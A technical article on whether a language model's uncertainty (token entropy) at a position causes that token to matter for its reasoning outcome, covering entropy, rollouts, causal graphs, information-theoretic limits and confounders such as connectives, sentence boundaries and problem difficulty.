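# Does a language model's uncertainty at a token make that token important? Correlation, causation and the interventions that could tell them apart

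## Token uncertainty, token importance and the causal question

Token entropy measures how uncertain a language model is about the next token. Researchers use it to pick out the tokens that matter most in a model's reasoning, and they have built training and compression methods on that selection. They do this because uncertain positions often fall at turning points in the reasoning. This correlation doesn't establish whether the uncertainty causes those positions to be important or only accompanies whatever does.

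### How a language model generates text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given some text, it computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, which form the next-token distribution. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words, in which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so every later distribution depends on the pick.

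Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same text always gets the same continuation. Random sampling draws a token according to its probability, so "the" would come up about one time in three. Most systems sample, and they adjust the probabilities with the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the leading token, and as it approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and at very high temperatures all tokens are nearly equally likely.

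Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. On a competition mathematics problem, this can run to thousands of tokens. Because the model takes its own working as input, one early token can affect everything after it.

### Token entropy

Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution. Writing p(w) for the probability of token w, and summing over the whole vocabulary:

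H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2 and in nats when they are natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit. If the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.98 × 0.029 + 0.02 × 5.64, or about 0.14 bits. If one token is certain, the entropy is zero.

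Temperature changes entropy directly. The probabilities below come from Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 2.00 |

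Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* that entropy is a property of the position, not of the token that appears there. The same word can appear at a high-entropy position in one sentence and a low-entropy position in the next. An unlikely token also doesn't imply high entropy. At the 98/2 position above, the 2% token will sometimes come up, but the entropy there is still 0.14 bits.

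Language models are close to certain about the next token at most positions. Wang and colleagues collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, generated on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth. If these figures are in nats, the usual unit in machine learning, the cutoff for the most uncertain fifth was about 0.97 bits, close to the entropy of a fair coin flip.

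### Uncertainty in the distribution, in the words and in the answer

Token entropy measures distributional uncertainty, which can differ from the expressed uncertainty of words like "maybe" and "wait". If training has made "wait" nearly automatic after a long calculation, the model may give it a probability of 0.99. The reader sees hesitation, but the entropy at that position is only about 0.08 bits if one other token takes the remaining 1%. The model may also state a number without hedging when its distribution is split evenly between two candidates.

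Even distributional uncertainty can be about several things at once. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, give the example "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12". Producing this sentence involves choosing whether to write a connecting word or content, which connecting word to use, and which content to write (12 or, say, 7). Token entropy combines the uncertainty about all three choices. An even split between "thus" and "so" gives one bit of entropy, even though the calculation may already be settled.

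Uncertainty about the final answer also differs from uncertainty about the next token. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that must name the current British head of state and begins by stating the year. It goes on to name Queen Elizabeth if it has written 2021 and King Charles if it has written 2024. By the time it reaches the name, the entropy is close to zero because the earlier text has almost determined the answer. Measuring uncertainty only at the name would therefore wrongly suggest that the model had been sure from the start. Conversely, a model can be uncertain about how to phrase a solution even when every phrasing leads to the same answer. Papamichalis and Ruane point to work by Wu and colleagues (2025) in which token entropy and the diversity of answers diverged during training.

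### Rollouts and outcome values

To learn what a token changes, researchers cut the text off at that token and have the model finish it many times. Each continuation is called a rollout, and the outcome distribution is how often each final answer occurs across rollouts from the same point. Bigelow and colleagues start from one response, the base path. At each position, they list the alternative tokens with high enough probability, substitute each one, sample a batch of rollouts and use a second language model to extract the final answers. This gives an outcome distribution for each candidate token.

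When a problem has a known correct answer, a single number is enough to score each candidate token. The outcome value of a token w, written v(w), is the probability that the final answer is correct if w is placed at the position and the model samples the rest. The value spread at a position is the distance between the outcome values of its candidates.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), which describes a Microsoft language model, examines a solution that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote to a mathematics problem. GPT-4o began with a 31% chance of success. The researchers estimated the chance again after every token by sampling 529 new completions, which kept the standard error of each estimate to about two percentage points. The jumps of interest were twenty points or more. In one, GPT-4o sampled "negative", which had a probability of 0.31, instead of "product", which had 0.66, and this turned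 a likely failure into a likely success. Later it sampled "(a)", with a probability of 0.12, instead of "(b)", with 0.88, and the chance of success dropped sharply. Many other tokens in the solution were far less probable than "negative" but had no such effect.

The probabilities in this example suggest that a token's entropy can be only loosely related to its consequences. The entropy was about 1.07 bits at "negative", where the draw was lucky, and about 0.53 bits at "(a)", where it was damaging. A cut-off near 0.97 bits, like the one for Qwen3-8B, would have selected the first token and missed the second. This is one solution, and the cut-off comes from another model, so the example only illustrates the possibility.

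### Four meanings of importance

"Important" has at least four meanings in this literature, and each corresponds to a different experiment.

Sampling importance is how much the outcome varies with the token the model draws, weighting each candidate by its probability. If V = Σ p(w) v(w) is the average outcome value at the position, a natural measure is the variance, Σ p(w) (v(w) − V)². The position where GPT-4o drew "negative" has high sampling importance because two tokens with a real chance of being drawn led to very different expected outcomes.

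Substitution importance is how much the outcome changes when an experimenter forces one token in place of another, whatever their probabilities. For example, forcing 2021 in place of 2024 changes the head of state. Substitution importance differs most clearly from sampling importance when the token is absurd. Bigelow and colleagues mention a story that begins "Billy woke up in a" and could continue with "hotel", "spaceship" or, if someone inserts it by hand, "coconut". Inserting "coconut" would transform the story, so its substitution importance is large, but it adds almost nothing to sampling importance because the model would almost never sample it. Bigelow and colleagues exclude such cases by reserving the term "forking token" for a token whose replacement by a probable alternative leads to a very different outcome. Wang and colleagues use the same term for any high-entropy token, without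 testing what happens when it is replaced.

A token's deletion importance is how much the outcome changes when someone removes or hides the token in an existing text and asks the model for the answer again. For example, if a finished solution contains "the width is 6", removing the 6 may leave the model unable to compute the area.

A token's training importance is how much the model's improvement depends on the learning signal from that token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on answers that a program can check, every token in a response normally helps update the model. Wang and colleagues updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, to see whether it would still improve.

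A token can score high on one of these and low on another. Suppose a model writes "wait", rechecks a sum and corrects it. Sampling "wait" may have saved the answer, but deleting the word afterwards does not change the answer, since the corrected sum is still in the text. The 6 in the example above may be copied from the question, with near-zero entropy and almost no sampling importance, and the answer can still fail without it. A deletion experiment therefore cannot refute a claim about sampling, and a result about training does not establish either kind of importance.

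### Interventions, confounders and counterfactuals

Two things can be correlated without one causing the other if a third factor, called a confounder, causes both. Candussio and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models*. When they cut chains of thought down to a fraction of their tokens, keeping the low-entropy tokens worked better than keeping random ones, but only on mathematics. They trace the advantage to digits. Being a digit is the confounder here. It gives a token low entropy, because there are few alternatives, and makes the token useful, because a mathematical answer needs the information it carries.

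The standard remedy is an intervention, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes as a causal process that comes from outside the system in a suitable way, whether or not a human starts it. The experimenter uses such a process to change one factor, leaves the others alone and watches the result. Because the change does not come from the suspected confounder, the confounder cannot explain what follows. This reasoning depends heavily on leaving the other factors alone, which can be difficult. Raising the temperature at a position, for example, increases its entropy but also makes unlikely tokens more frequent, and some of those may be bad tokens.

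A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened otherwise, for example that the answer would have been King Charles if the model had written 2024. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, a causal model predicts the effects of interventions and also assigns a truth value or a probability to counterfactuals. In most sciences, nobody can observe the alternative outcome, such as what would have happened to a patient who took a drug if the same patient had not taken it. The survey *Causal Inference* (2025) describes an approach by the statistician Philip Dawid that avoids counterfactuals and uses only observable quantities. Language models are unusually well suited to testing counterfactuals because an experimenter can restore the exact text up to a position, put a different token there and run the model again as often as the budget allows.

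Forcing 2024 in place of 2021 shows that the choice of year affects the answer, but not that it does so because the model was uncertain about the year. The entropy at that position was the same in both runs, and a test of the effect of uncertainty has to change the uncertainty.

### The puzzle

In 2025, Wang and colleagues claimed that uncertain tokens decide the direction of reasoning, and reported that training on only the most uncertain fifth of tokens matched or beat training on all of them. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) repeats the idea in its definition of token entropy, describing high-entropy moments as "critical forks". But Candussio and colleagues found that selecting sentences from a chain of thought by high or low entropy works no better than selecting them at random. They found one advantage when selecting individual tokens, and it came from the digits. *Detecting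 Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) uses entropy to shortlist tokens but tests their effect separately, on the grounds that uncertainty alone does not imply causal importance.

Part of the conflict arises because "important" refers to training in one result and to deletion in the other. The rest is a disagreement about why uncertainty and importance are related, for which there are three candidate explanations. In the direct-cause explanation, changing the uncertainty at a position changes how much the token there matters, even if the candidate tokens and their outcome values are held fixed. In the common-cause explanation, an open decision in the problem, such as which method to try, produces both. In the limit explanation, uncertainty only caps how much the outcome can vary with the token drawn, and the differences between the candidate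 tokens come from elsewhere.

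## Three ways uncertainty and importance could be linked

The direct-cause, common-cause and limit explanations differ in where they place uncertainty among the causes of a finished text. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) represents those causes as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each give one variable as a function of its direct causes.

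### The causal graph of a single token

In this model, generating a token takes two steps. First, the text so far and the network's architecture and weights determine the next-token distribution. That distribution and a random input, called the noise, then determine the token. The noise at each position is independent of the prompt and of the noise at every other position.

A fuller graph adds the model's internal state between the text and the distribution. This state is made up of activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes from the layer before, and the last layer produces the logits. The text and the weights determine the internal state, which determines the distribution, and the distribution and the noise together determine the token. The distribution also determines the entropy, but no arrow leads from the entropy to the token because the sampler uses only the probabilities.

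An uncertain position can affect the rest of the text by two routes. On the token route, the distribution influences which token the model produces, and that token influences what follows. On the state route, the internal state that gave rise to the distribution influences later positions, whichever token the model produces. The state route exists because transformers, the architecture behind most language models, store part of the state from every position in a memory called the key-value cache and use it to compute later positions.

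In ordinary generation, the text and the weights determine everything in the cache, which is why Chatzi and colleagues can leave it out of their graph. To see the state route, an experimenter has to change the state while keeping the text the same. Huang and Liu (2026) did this in *When Every Choice Is Correct*. They asked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick an integer from 1 to 30, and it answered 17. When they increased one activation just before the answer, it answered 15. The model writes these numbers digit by digit, so both answers began with the same token, 1. They removed the edit before the model processed that token, so only the stored state could carry the difference to the second digit. When they copied the affected part of the cache from one run into the other, the second digit changed with it.

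Huang and Liu chose this prompt because its top answer had changed, which only one of the edits they measured across eighteen prompts had caused. The answers 17 and 15 were already nearly tied before the edit. On another prompt, where 17 had a large lead, a similar edit reduced the log-odds of 7 over 5 only from 10.9 to 10.6, and the answer stayed at 17. The experiment shows that the state route exists, but not that it often changes answers.

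Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, found the same route in text that a model reads before it answers. One prompt contained a rule that only pending orders may be cancelled, followed by the status of an order. Li replaced the stored state of the status word with the state for a different status and left the states of later tokens unchanged. The model still decided according to the old status, because it had already stored its conclusion at later positions, often punctuation marks and line breaks. When Li inserted the opposite conclusion at those positions, the model followed it despite the status in the text. But when Qwen3-8B wrote out a chain of thought first, replacing the state of the status word alone was enough to change its decision, so the state route may matter less in the long written reasoning where researchers usually measure token entropy.

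Neither experiment shows that later positions use uncertainty itself. The logits never enter the cache, so later positions have access only to the activations that produced those logits. For the same reason, changing the temperature at one position affects later positions only through the sampled token, while editing the internal state can affect them through both the token and the cached activations.

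The graph also shows why the effect of a token is easier to measure than the effect of entropy. Once the text so far is fixed, only the noise decides which token comes next, and the noise at that position affects the answer only through that token. Sampling is therefore a randomised experiment on the token. If rollouts that continue with "2021" end differently from rollouts that continue with "2024", the choice of year caused the difference. Entropy is not randomised this way, because it is the same in every rollout from a given text. Comparing high entropy with low entropy means comparing different positions, which also differ in their text and internal state. Those differences can affect both the entropy and the answer, so they can confound every such comparison.

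### The limit on sampling importance

Variance is one measure of sampling importance. Another is the mutual information between the token and the answer, which is how much learning the token reduces uncertainty about the answer. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals how much learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the token. With T for the token, A for the answer and the text so far held fixed:

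I(T; A) = H(T) − H(T | A)

The mutual information between the token and the answer is H(T) − H(T | A), where H(T) is the token entropy and H(T | A) is the uncertainty about the token that remains once the answer is known. Since H(T | A) cannot be negative, the mutual information cannot exceed the token entropy. At a position with 0.14 bits of entropy, the token can carry at most 0.14 bits of information about the answer, regardless of how the model works internally.

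Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for whole steps of reasoning in *Making Slow Thinking Faster*. They define step entropy as the sum of the token entropies within a step, and prove that the information a step carries about the answer, given all the other steps, cannot exceed its step entropy. They infer that low-entropy steps are potentially redundant.

The lemma differs from the limit on a single token because "all the other steps" includes the later ones. For example, if a model writes "wait" and then corrects a sum, the step containing "wait" may add no information about the answer once the corrected sum is known, even though the answer would have been wrong without that step.

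The inference to redundancy can also fail when the model always writes a step in the same way. Such a step never varies, so it has zero entropy and zero mutual information with the answer. Deleting it can still change the answer, because the deletion creates a text that the model would not have produced by itself. Deletion importance therefore needs its own measure. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), for example, masks a token and calculates how far the predicted distribution over answers moves. That score does not use the probability with which the model originally drew the token.

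Most uncertain tokens must carry far less information about success than their entropy allows. A right-or-wrong outcome has at most one bit of entropy. By the chain rule of information theory, the information each token adds about the outcome, given the tokens before it, sums to at most that one bit on average. Wang and colleagues measured entropies above 0.672 at a fifth of positions. In a chain of 5,000 tokens, those 1,000 positions alone would contribute more than 670 bits of entropy. At most one bit of this can concern whether the answer is right, so nearly all of the uncertainty in a long chain of thought must be about something else.

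### Outcome variance

The variance measure shows how uncertainty and consequences combine. Suppose a position has two candidate tokens, with probabilities p and 1 − p and outcome values a and b. The average outcome value is V = pa + (1 − p)b. The distances of the two outcome values from this average are:

a − V = (1 − p)(a − b)

b − V = −p(a − b)

Squaring each distance, weighting it by the token's probability and adding gives:

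variance = p(1 − p)²(a − b)² + (1 − p)p²(a − b)² = p(1 − p)(a − b)²

The variance depends on uncertainty through p(1 − p) and on the value spread through (a − b)². The first factor is 0.25 for an even split and approaches zero as either token becomes certain. If either factor is zero, the variance is zero. The values a and b already include the state route, because the model can use its cache during the rollouts that estimate them.

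With more than two candidates, the variance is no longer such a simple product, but the token entropy still limits it. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, implies that the variance is at most about 0.35 times the mutual information in bits, and so at most 0.35 times the token entropy. Wang and colleagues found entropy below 0.01 at just over half of all positions. If their figure is in nats, the variance at those positions cannot exceed 0.005, which means the draw changes the chance of success by a standard deviation of at most about seven percentage points.

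### Three worked cases

The three cases below use invented numbers. The last column gives the substitution effect, the difference in the chance of success when an experimenter forces one token instead of the other.

| Case | Probabilities | Outcome values | Entropy (bits) | Outcome variance | Information about success (bits) | Substitution effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real fork | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
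| Two synonyms | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Confident but consequential | 0.98 / 0.02 | 0.9 / 0.3 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.6 |

At the real fork, the model succeeds 60% of the time on average, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.97 bits. After the token is sampled, the chance of success is either 0.9 or 0.3, and the average remaining entropy is about 0.68 bits. The token therefore carries about 0.30 bits of information about success. Most of the uncertainty about success depends on later tokens, even though this token has a full bit of entropy and a large value spread.

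The synonyms have the same entropy as the fork but no importance. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives a real example: a model was split between "company" and "company's", so the entropy was high, but the choice barely changed the meaning. The paper therefore uses entropy only to shortlist positions, then substitutes tokens and generates continuations to see which positions matter.

Judging by eye which tokens are synonyms is risky, though, because even a choice between connecting words like "thus" and "so" can affect what comes next. Papamichalis and Ruane found that in one reasoning model, a connecting word carried 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits) of information about the first content word after it. This doesn't measure the effect on the final answer, but it is a reason to test connecting words instead of assuming they don't matter.

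At the confident position, the model samples the same token in 49 of 50 rollouts, and 90% of those rollouts succeed, so the position would look unimportant in ordinary sampling. Forcing the other token would lower the success rate to 30%, just as at the fork. A filter that keeps only high-entropy positions would discard this one.

Whether uncertainty makes a token important therefore depends on the kind of importance. Suppose we change the probabilities at the confident position from 98/2 to 50/50 without changing the outcome values. The variance rises about thirteenfold, from 0.007 to 0.09, so sampling importance increases. The substitution effect stays at 0.6, because a − b does not depend on the probabilities. The average success rate falls from 89% to 60%, because the model now draws the worse token half the time. At a position with two synonyms, changing the probabilities would affect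 none of these quantities.

### Why "changing the entropy" is ambiguous

The change from 98/2 to 50/50 specified a whole distribution, whereas an instruction to raise the entropy to one bit would not have, because many distributions have that entropy.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, analyse this problem with a hypothetical example in which total cholesterol depends on HDL, which helps prevent heart disease, and LDL, which helps cause it. Total cholesterol is medium if one is high and the other is low. The probability of heart disease is then 0.1 if HDL is the high one and 0.8 if LDL is. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect on heart disease. A randomised trial would still produce a number, but nothing in the trial would show that the number depended on how the treatment had changed HDL and LDL.

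Different distributions can have the same entropy, just as different mixes of HDL and LDL can give the same total cholesterol. Suppose a position has four candidate tokens, A, B, C and D, with outcome values of 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0. The model initially assigns 98% probability to A and 2% to B. The table shows three ways of raising the entropy to one bit, and a fourth change that does not affect it.

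| New distribution | Entropy (bits) | Average success | Outcome variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0.5, C 0.5 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| A 0.5, B 0.5 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| A 0.5, D 0.5 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| A 0.02, B 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.007 |

An experimenter who used the first distribution would conclude that raising entropy is harmless, while one who used the third would conclude that it halves the success rate. In the last row, swapping the two probabilities leaves the entropy unchanged but cuts average success from 89% to 31%, so it would also be a mistake to assume that success stays the same whenever entropy does.

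Spirtes and Scheines point out that manipulating a summary can have a definite effect on one variable and an indefinite effect on another. For example, if heart disease depended only on total cholesterol, it would not matter which component a treatment changed. Entropy behaves similarly when there are exactly two candidate tokens. Setting the entropy then fixes the two probabilities but not which token gets which. The variance is the same either way, but the average success rate differs. With three or more candidates, setting the entropy generally fixes neither the variance nor the average success rate.

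The ambiguity also affects comparisons between positions. Papamichalis and Ruane construct two positions. At the first, the model is unsure whether to write a connecting word and which to use. At the second, it is unsure about the content. The first has higher token entropy, although its uncertainty about the content is only one-sixteenth as large. Ranking positions by entropy treats these kinds of uncertainty as interchangeable. A claim about the effect of entropy therefore has to specify which probabilities differ and whether the outcome values stayed the same.

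### The direct-cause explanation

The direct-cause explanation is strongest for sampling importance. If two tokens lead to outcomes of different value, moving their probabilities closer together increases the variance of the outcome. This effect is causal, because a model that splits its draws between a good token and a bad one will produce more varied results.

Training can also link uncertainty and importance directly. Many reinforcement learning methods adjust a model by increasing or decreasing the log-probability of the tokens it sampled. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.02 for a token with a probability of 0.98 and 0.5 for a token with a probability of 0.5. Near-certain tokens therefore usually produce small changes at the logits, even when they greatly affect the answer.

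The explanation cannot work for substitution importance, because it holds the outcome values fixed, which also fixes the difference between them. If researchers find that forced substitutions have larger effects at uncertain positions, something else about those positions must be the cause. An experimenter who raises entropy by editing the internal state can easily miss this, because the edit may also change the outcome values by the state route. The resulting change in importance would then look like an effect of uncertainty.

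If changing the probabilities while holding the candidates and their outcome values fixed left deletion or training importance unchanged, that would count against the explanation. No such experiment could refute the explanation for sampling importance, because the formula guarantees an effect wherever the outcome values differ. The size of that effect remains an open question. If sampling importance varied among uncertain positions mainly because the spread of outcome values varied, differences in uncertainty would account for little of the variation.

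### The common-cause explanation

Suppose a model could solve a geometry problem with coordinates or with similar triangles, and the text so far does not settle which. The model has learned from solutions of both kinds, so it divides its probability between the words that would begin each method. Coordinates may lead to long algebra in which the model often makes mistakes, while similar triangles give the answer in three lines. The unsettled choice of method produces both the entropy and the value spread, and neither causes the other.

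Some evidence fits this picture. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies planning tokens, which set the strategy of a solution, by their function in the text. Most of them were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. Planning tokens would be uncertain if the model had not yet settled on a strategy, and uncertainty about phrasing would explain many of the other high-entropy tokens. However, classifying tokens by function does not establish that replacing a planning token changes the answer.

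Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, looked for open decisions in a model's internal states. They trained a simple predictor to estimate the outcome distribution at each position from the internal states of Llama-3.2 3B, the model that wrote the text. Its error was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a predictor that used Gemma-2 2B's internal states for the same text. This suggests that Llama's internal states contain information about its possible answers beyond what another model can get from the words. The gap could also arise because Gemma, the smaller model, represents the problems less well. The comparison covered only ten problems.

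In another experiment, Zur and colleagues tried to steer Llama towards a particular answer by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations. In a problem about profit and loss, steering towards "3% profit" worked fairly well until the model wrote the word "loss", and then almost stopped working. Across positions, steering success correlated (0.57) with the probability that the model would give that answer without steering. If the model had not yet settled on an answer before that word, that would explain why the outcome was both uncertain and easy to change. But the experiment measured uncertainty about the final answer and did not test whether token entropy follows the same pattern.

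Open decisions may not always produce both high entropy and a large value spread. A model that has learned which method works better should put most of its probability on that method, and training on correct answers encourages this. The position then has a large value spread but little entropy, like the confident case above. An open decision produces high entropy only while the model has not learned which option is better, or has not learned to favor it. Successful training could therefore weaken the correlation between entropy and value spread, or even reverse it.

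If this explanation is right, the correlation should disappear among positions with the same kind of decision. If entropy still predicted the value spread there, some other factor would have to link the two. Testing this requires identifying open decisions without using entropy or outcomes, since using either would make the reasoning circular.

### The limit explanation

The limit explanation needs no assumptions about how a model reasons, because the bound holds for every model and every text. The bound can also produce a correlation by itself. Suppose every position in a chain of thought had two candidates and a value spread of 0.6. The variance would be 0.007 where the probabilities were split 98/2 and 0.09 where they were split 50/50. Researchers would find that uncertain tokens have far more sampling importance, even though the choice was equally consequential at every position.

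The explanation also fits the asymmetry in the worked cases. Low entropy guarantees low sampling importance, while high entropy allows anything from none to a great deal. If sampling importance were plotted against entropy, the points would fill the area under a rising line.

Forced substitution can test whether the limit alone explains the correlation between uncertainty and sampling importance, because the size of a substitution effect does not depend on the probabilities. If the value spread were systematically larger at high-entropy positions, uncertainty would accompany more consequential choices. The limit would not explain that pattern, but a common cause might. If the value spread were unrelated to entropy, the limit would be enough to explain the correlation.

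The limit does not apply to deletion importance. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) identifies the tokens a model needs to reason well by removing tokens and measuring the damage. These tokens occurred across the whole range of entropy. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the correlation between entropy and damage was between −0.07 and 0.07.

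## What uncertain tokens have in common besides uncertainty

Positions where a language model is uncertain also differ from other positions in the kind of word the model writes, where they fall in a sentence, and how many wordings would work. Any of these differences could confound the correlation between uncertainty and importance.

### Word lists

Wang and colleagues averaged each token's entropy over all its occurrences in their million-token sample of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. They listed the 100 tokens with the highest averages and the 100 with the lowest, counting only tokens that occurred more than 100 times. The high-entropy list contains connectives such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", and words such as "suppose" and "define" that introduce an assumption or a definition. The low-entropy list is mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions.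 They conclude that the most uncertain tokens link one part of the reasoning to the next, while the most certain ones finish a word or phrase that has already begun.

The lists show which words Qwen3-8B tends to write when it is uncertain, but they cannot show that those words change the answer, because they were compiled without any intervention. They also assign the entropy of a position to whichever token the model sampled there. If the model is split evenly between "thus" and "12", the position raises the average for "thus" in half of the samples and for "12" in the other half.

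Averages also don't reflect how often a token occurs. Suppose "unless" occurs 200 times with an average entropy of 1.5, while a line break occurs 40,000 times with a low average but has an entropy above 1.5 in 2,000 of those cases. The list would include "unless" and leave out the line break. But a method that selects the most uncertain positions would mostly select line breaks.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report a conflicting list in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*. Among the most uncertain 1% of positions in text from Qwen3-14B-Base, they found mostly common mathematical terms such as "sqrt" and "times" and formatting such as line breaks, which they regard as having little to do with exploring new ideas. The other list came from Qwen3-8B, which had already learned to reason at length, whereas Qwen3-14B-Base was at the start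 of its reinforcement learning. The disagreement could come from the models, the method of counting or both.

Huang and colleagues found the expected words when they looked for low probability instead. The 1% of tokens with the lowest probabilities included "But", "Wait", "Perhaps" and "Alternatively". A high-entropy filter can miss these words, because an improbable token can appear where the model is nearly certain of another. But low probability isn't a reliable sign of importance either. The same 1% contained stray line breaks and formatting debris, and Huang and colleagues had to filter out the least probable tokens to keep their training method stable.

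A word's usual entropy can also change with training. After 256 steps of GRPO, a widely used RLVR method that compares several answers to the same question, words like "wait" and "perhaps" appeared mainly at positions with low entropy, where the model gave them a high probability. A list of high-entropy words compiled at that stage might have left them out.

### Word class

Park and Lei (2026), in *Where Reasoning Breaks*, measured how much more common connectives are at uncertain positions. They compiled connecting words and phrases for ten kinds of relation, including cause, contrast and condition, but left out "and" and "or" because these mostly serve a grammatical function. They ran two small models, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-instruct, on logic puzzles from the ZebraLogic benchmark. Connectives made up 4% of Gemma's tokens and 7% of Phi's, but 18% to 19% of the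 most uncertain tenth of tokens in both models.

The table gives the percentage of tokens in each class that had an entropy above 1.0.

| Word class | Gemma-3-4b-it | Phi-4-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Connectives | 40.9 | 56.8 |
| All other tokens | 7.1 | 23.0 |
| Negations | 12.3 | 34.5 |
| Quantifiers | 6.9 | 42.8 |
| Numbers | 1.0 | 20.6 |
| Punctuation | 3.7 | 25.3 |

Connectives exceeded the entropy threshold at the highest rate in both models, and this held at every other threshold Park and Lei tried. But 59% of Gemma's connectives fell below the threshold, and even among its most uncertain 1% of tokens, 77% were not connectives, compared with 86% for Phi. Word class and entropy are therefore clearly related, but neither is an adequate substitute for the other.

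The other classes depend much more on the model. Gemma was almost never uncertain about a number, which fits the pruning results of Candussio and colleagues, where digits were useful and had low entropy. Phi was uncertain about a fifth of its numbers, so confounding from numbers may be weaker in some models.

Word class could confound the link between uncertainty and importance. Connectives often mark a change of direction, where a writer might object, conclude or give an example, so a model trained on human writing should be uncertain there. The connective also constrains the sentence that follows. An experimenter could separate word class from uncertainty by comparing uncertain and confident occurrences of the same word. If an uncertain "thus" affected the answer no more than a confident one, the correlation would be due more to the word than to the model's uncertainty.

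### Sentence boundaries, wording and formatting

Many connectives open a sentence, so their entropy may come from their position. Far more tokens can follow a full stop than can continue a partly written word. A new step of reasoning can also begin at the start of a sentence, so replacing a token there can change the whole step, while replacing one near the end of the sentence leaves most of the step in place.

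*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (He, Wu and Wang, 2026) provides indirect evidence on position. The researchers sampled 400 solutions to 100 mathematics problems, then recalculated the probability of every token after adding a comment to the prompt that the solution was either correct and brilliant or wrong and incoherent. More than 80% of tokens barely changed in probability under either comment. The large changes were concentrated on full stops and on words such as "The", "So", "But", "Wait" and "Therefore", while the probabilities of digits and operators mostly changed little.

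Full stops with large changes usually ended sentences, while those with near-zero changes were usually decimal points. The symbol is the same, so the difference must come from the context.

These changes in probability are related to entropy, though they don't measure it. Changing the logit of a near-certain token barely changes its log-probability, so the comments may have had little effect on the probabilities of digits partly because the model was already nearly certain of them.

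He et al. interpret the large changes differently. They describe the affected tokens as highly substitutable, meaning that other words could do the same job. If they are right, interchangeable wording accounts for much of the uncertainty at connectives. A choice among six equally likely phrasings of the same step has 2.58 bits of entropy and no value spread, so ranking positions by entropy would put it above an even choice between a good method and a bad one, which has only one bit.

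However, He et al. judged whether words could be substituted by looking at the words themselves, and did not replace any to see whether the answers changed. Their lists also count occurrences, so frequent words appear in both. Praise raised the log-probability of "The" by more than 0.1 in 8,328 cases but left it almost unchanged in 66,152 others.

Formatting also adds entropy. A model may be unsure whether to put an equation on a new line, and this choice seems unlikely to affect the result. Formatting and interchangeable wording would therefore weaken the correlation between uncertainty and importance, because they add uncertain positions that matter little. Word class and sentence boundaries could strengthen it, because they may raise both. The overall correlation depends on the mix of positions in the text, so it could be weak even if uncertainty and importance are strongly linked among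 positions of the same kind.

### Problem difficulty

No token can have much sampling importance on a problem that the model nearly always or almost never solves. If V is the average chance of success at a position, the outcome variance there cannot exceed V(1 − V). This limit is 0.25 when V is 0.5, but only about 0.01 when V is 0.99 or 0.01.

If problems of medium difficulty also made the model more uncertain, pooling them with easy ones would make uncertain tokens look important. This could happen even if uncertainty and importance were unrelated within each problem.

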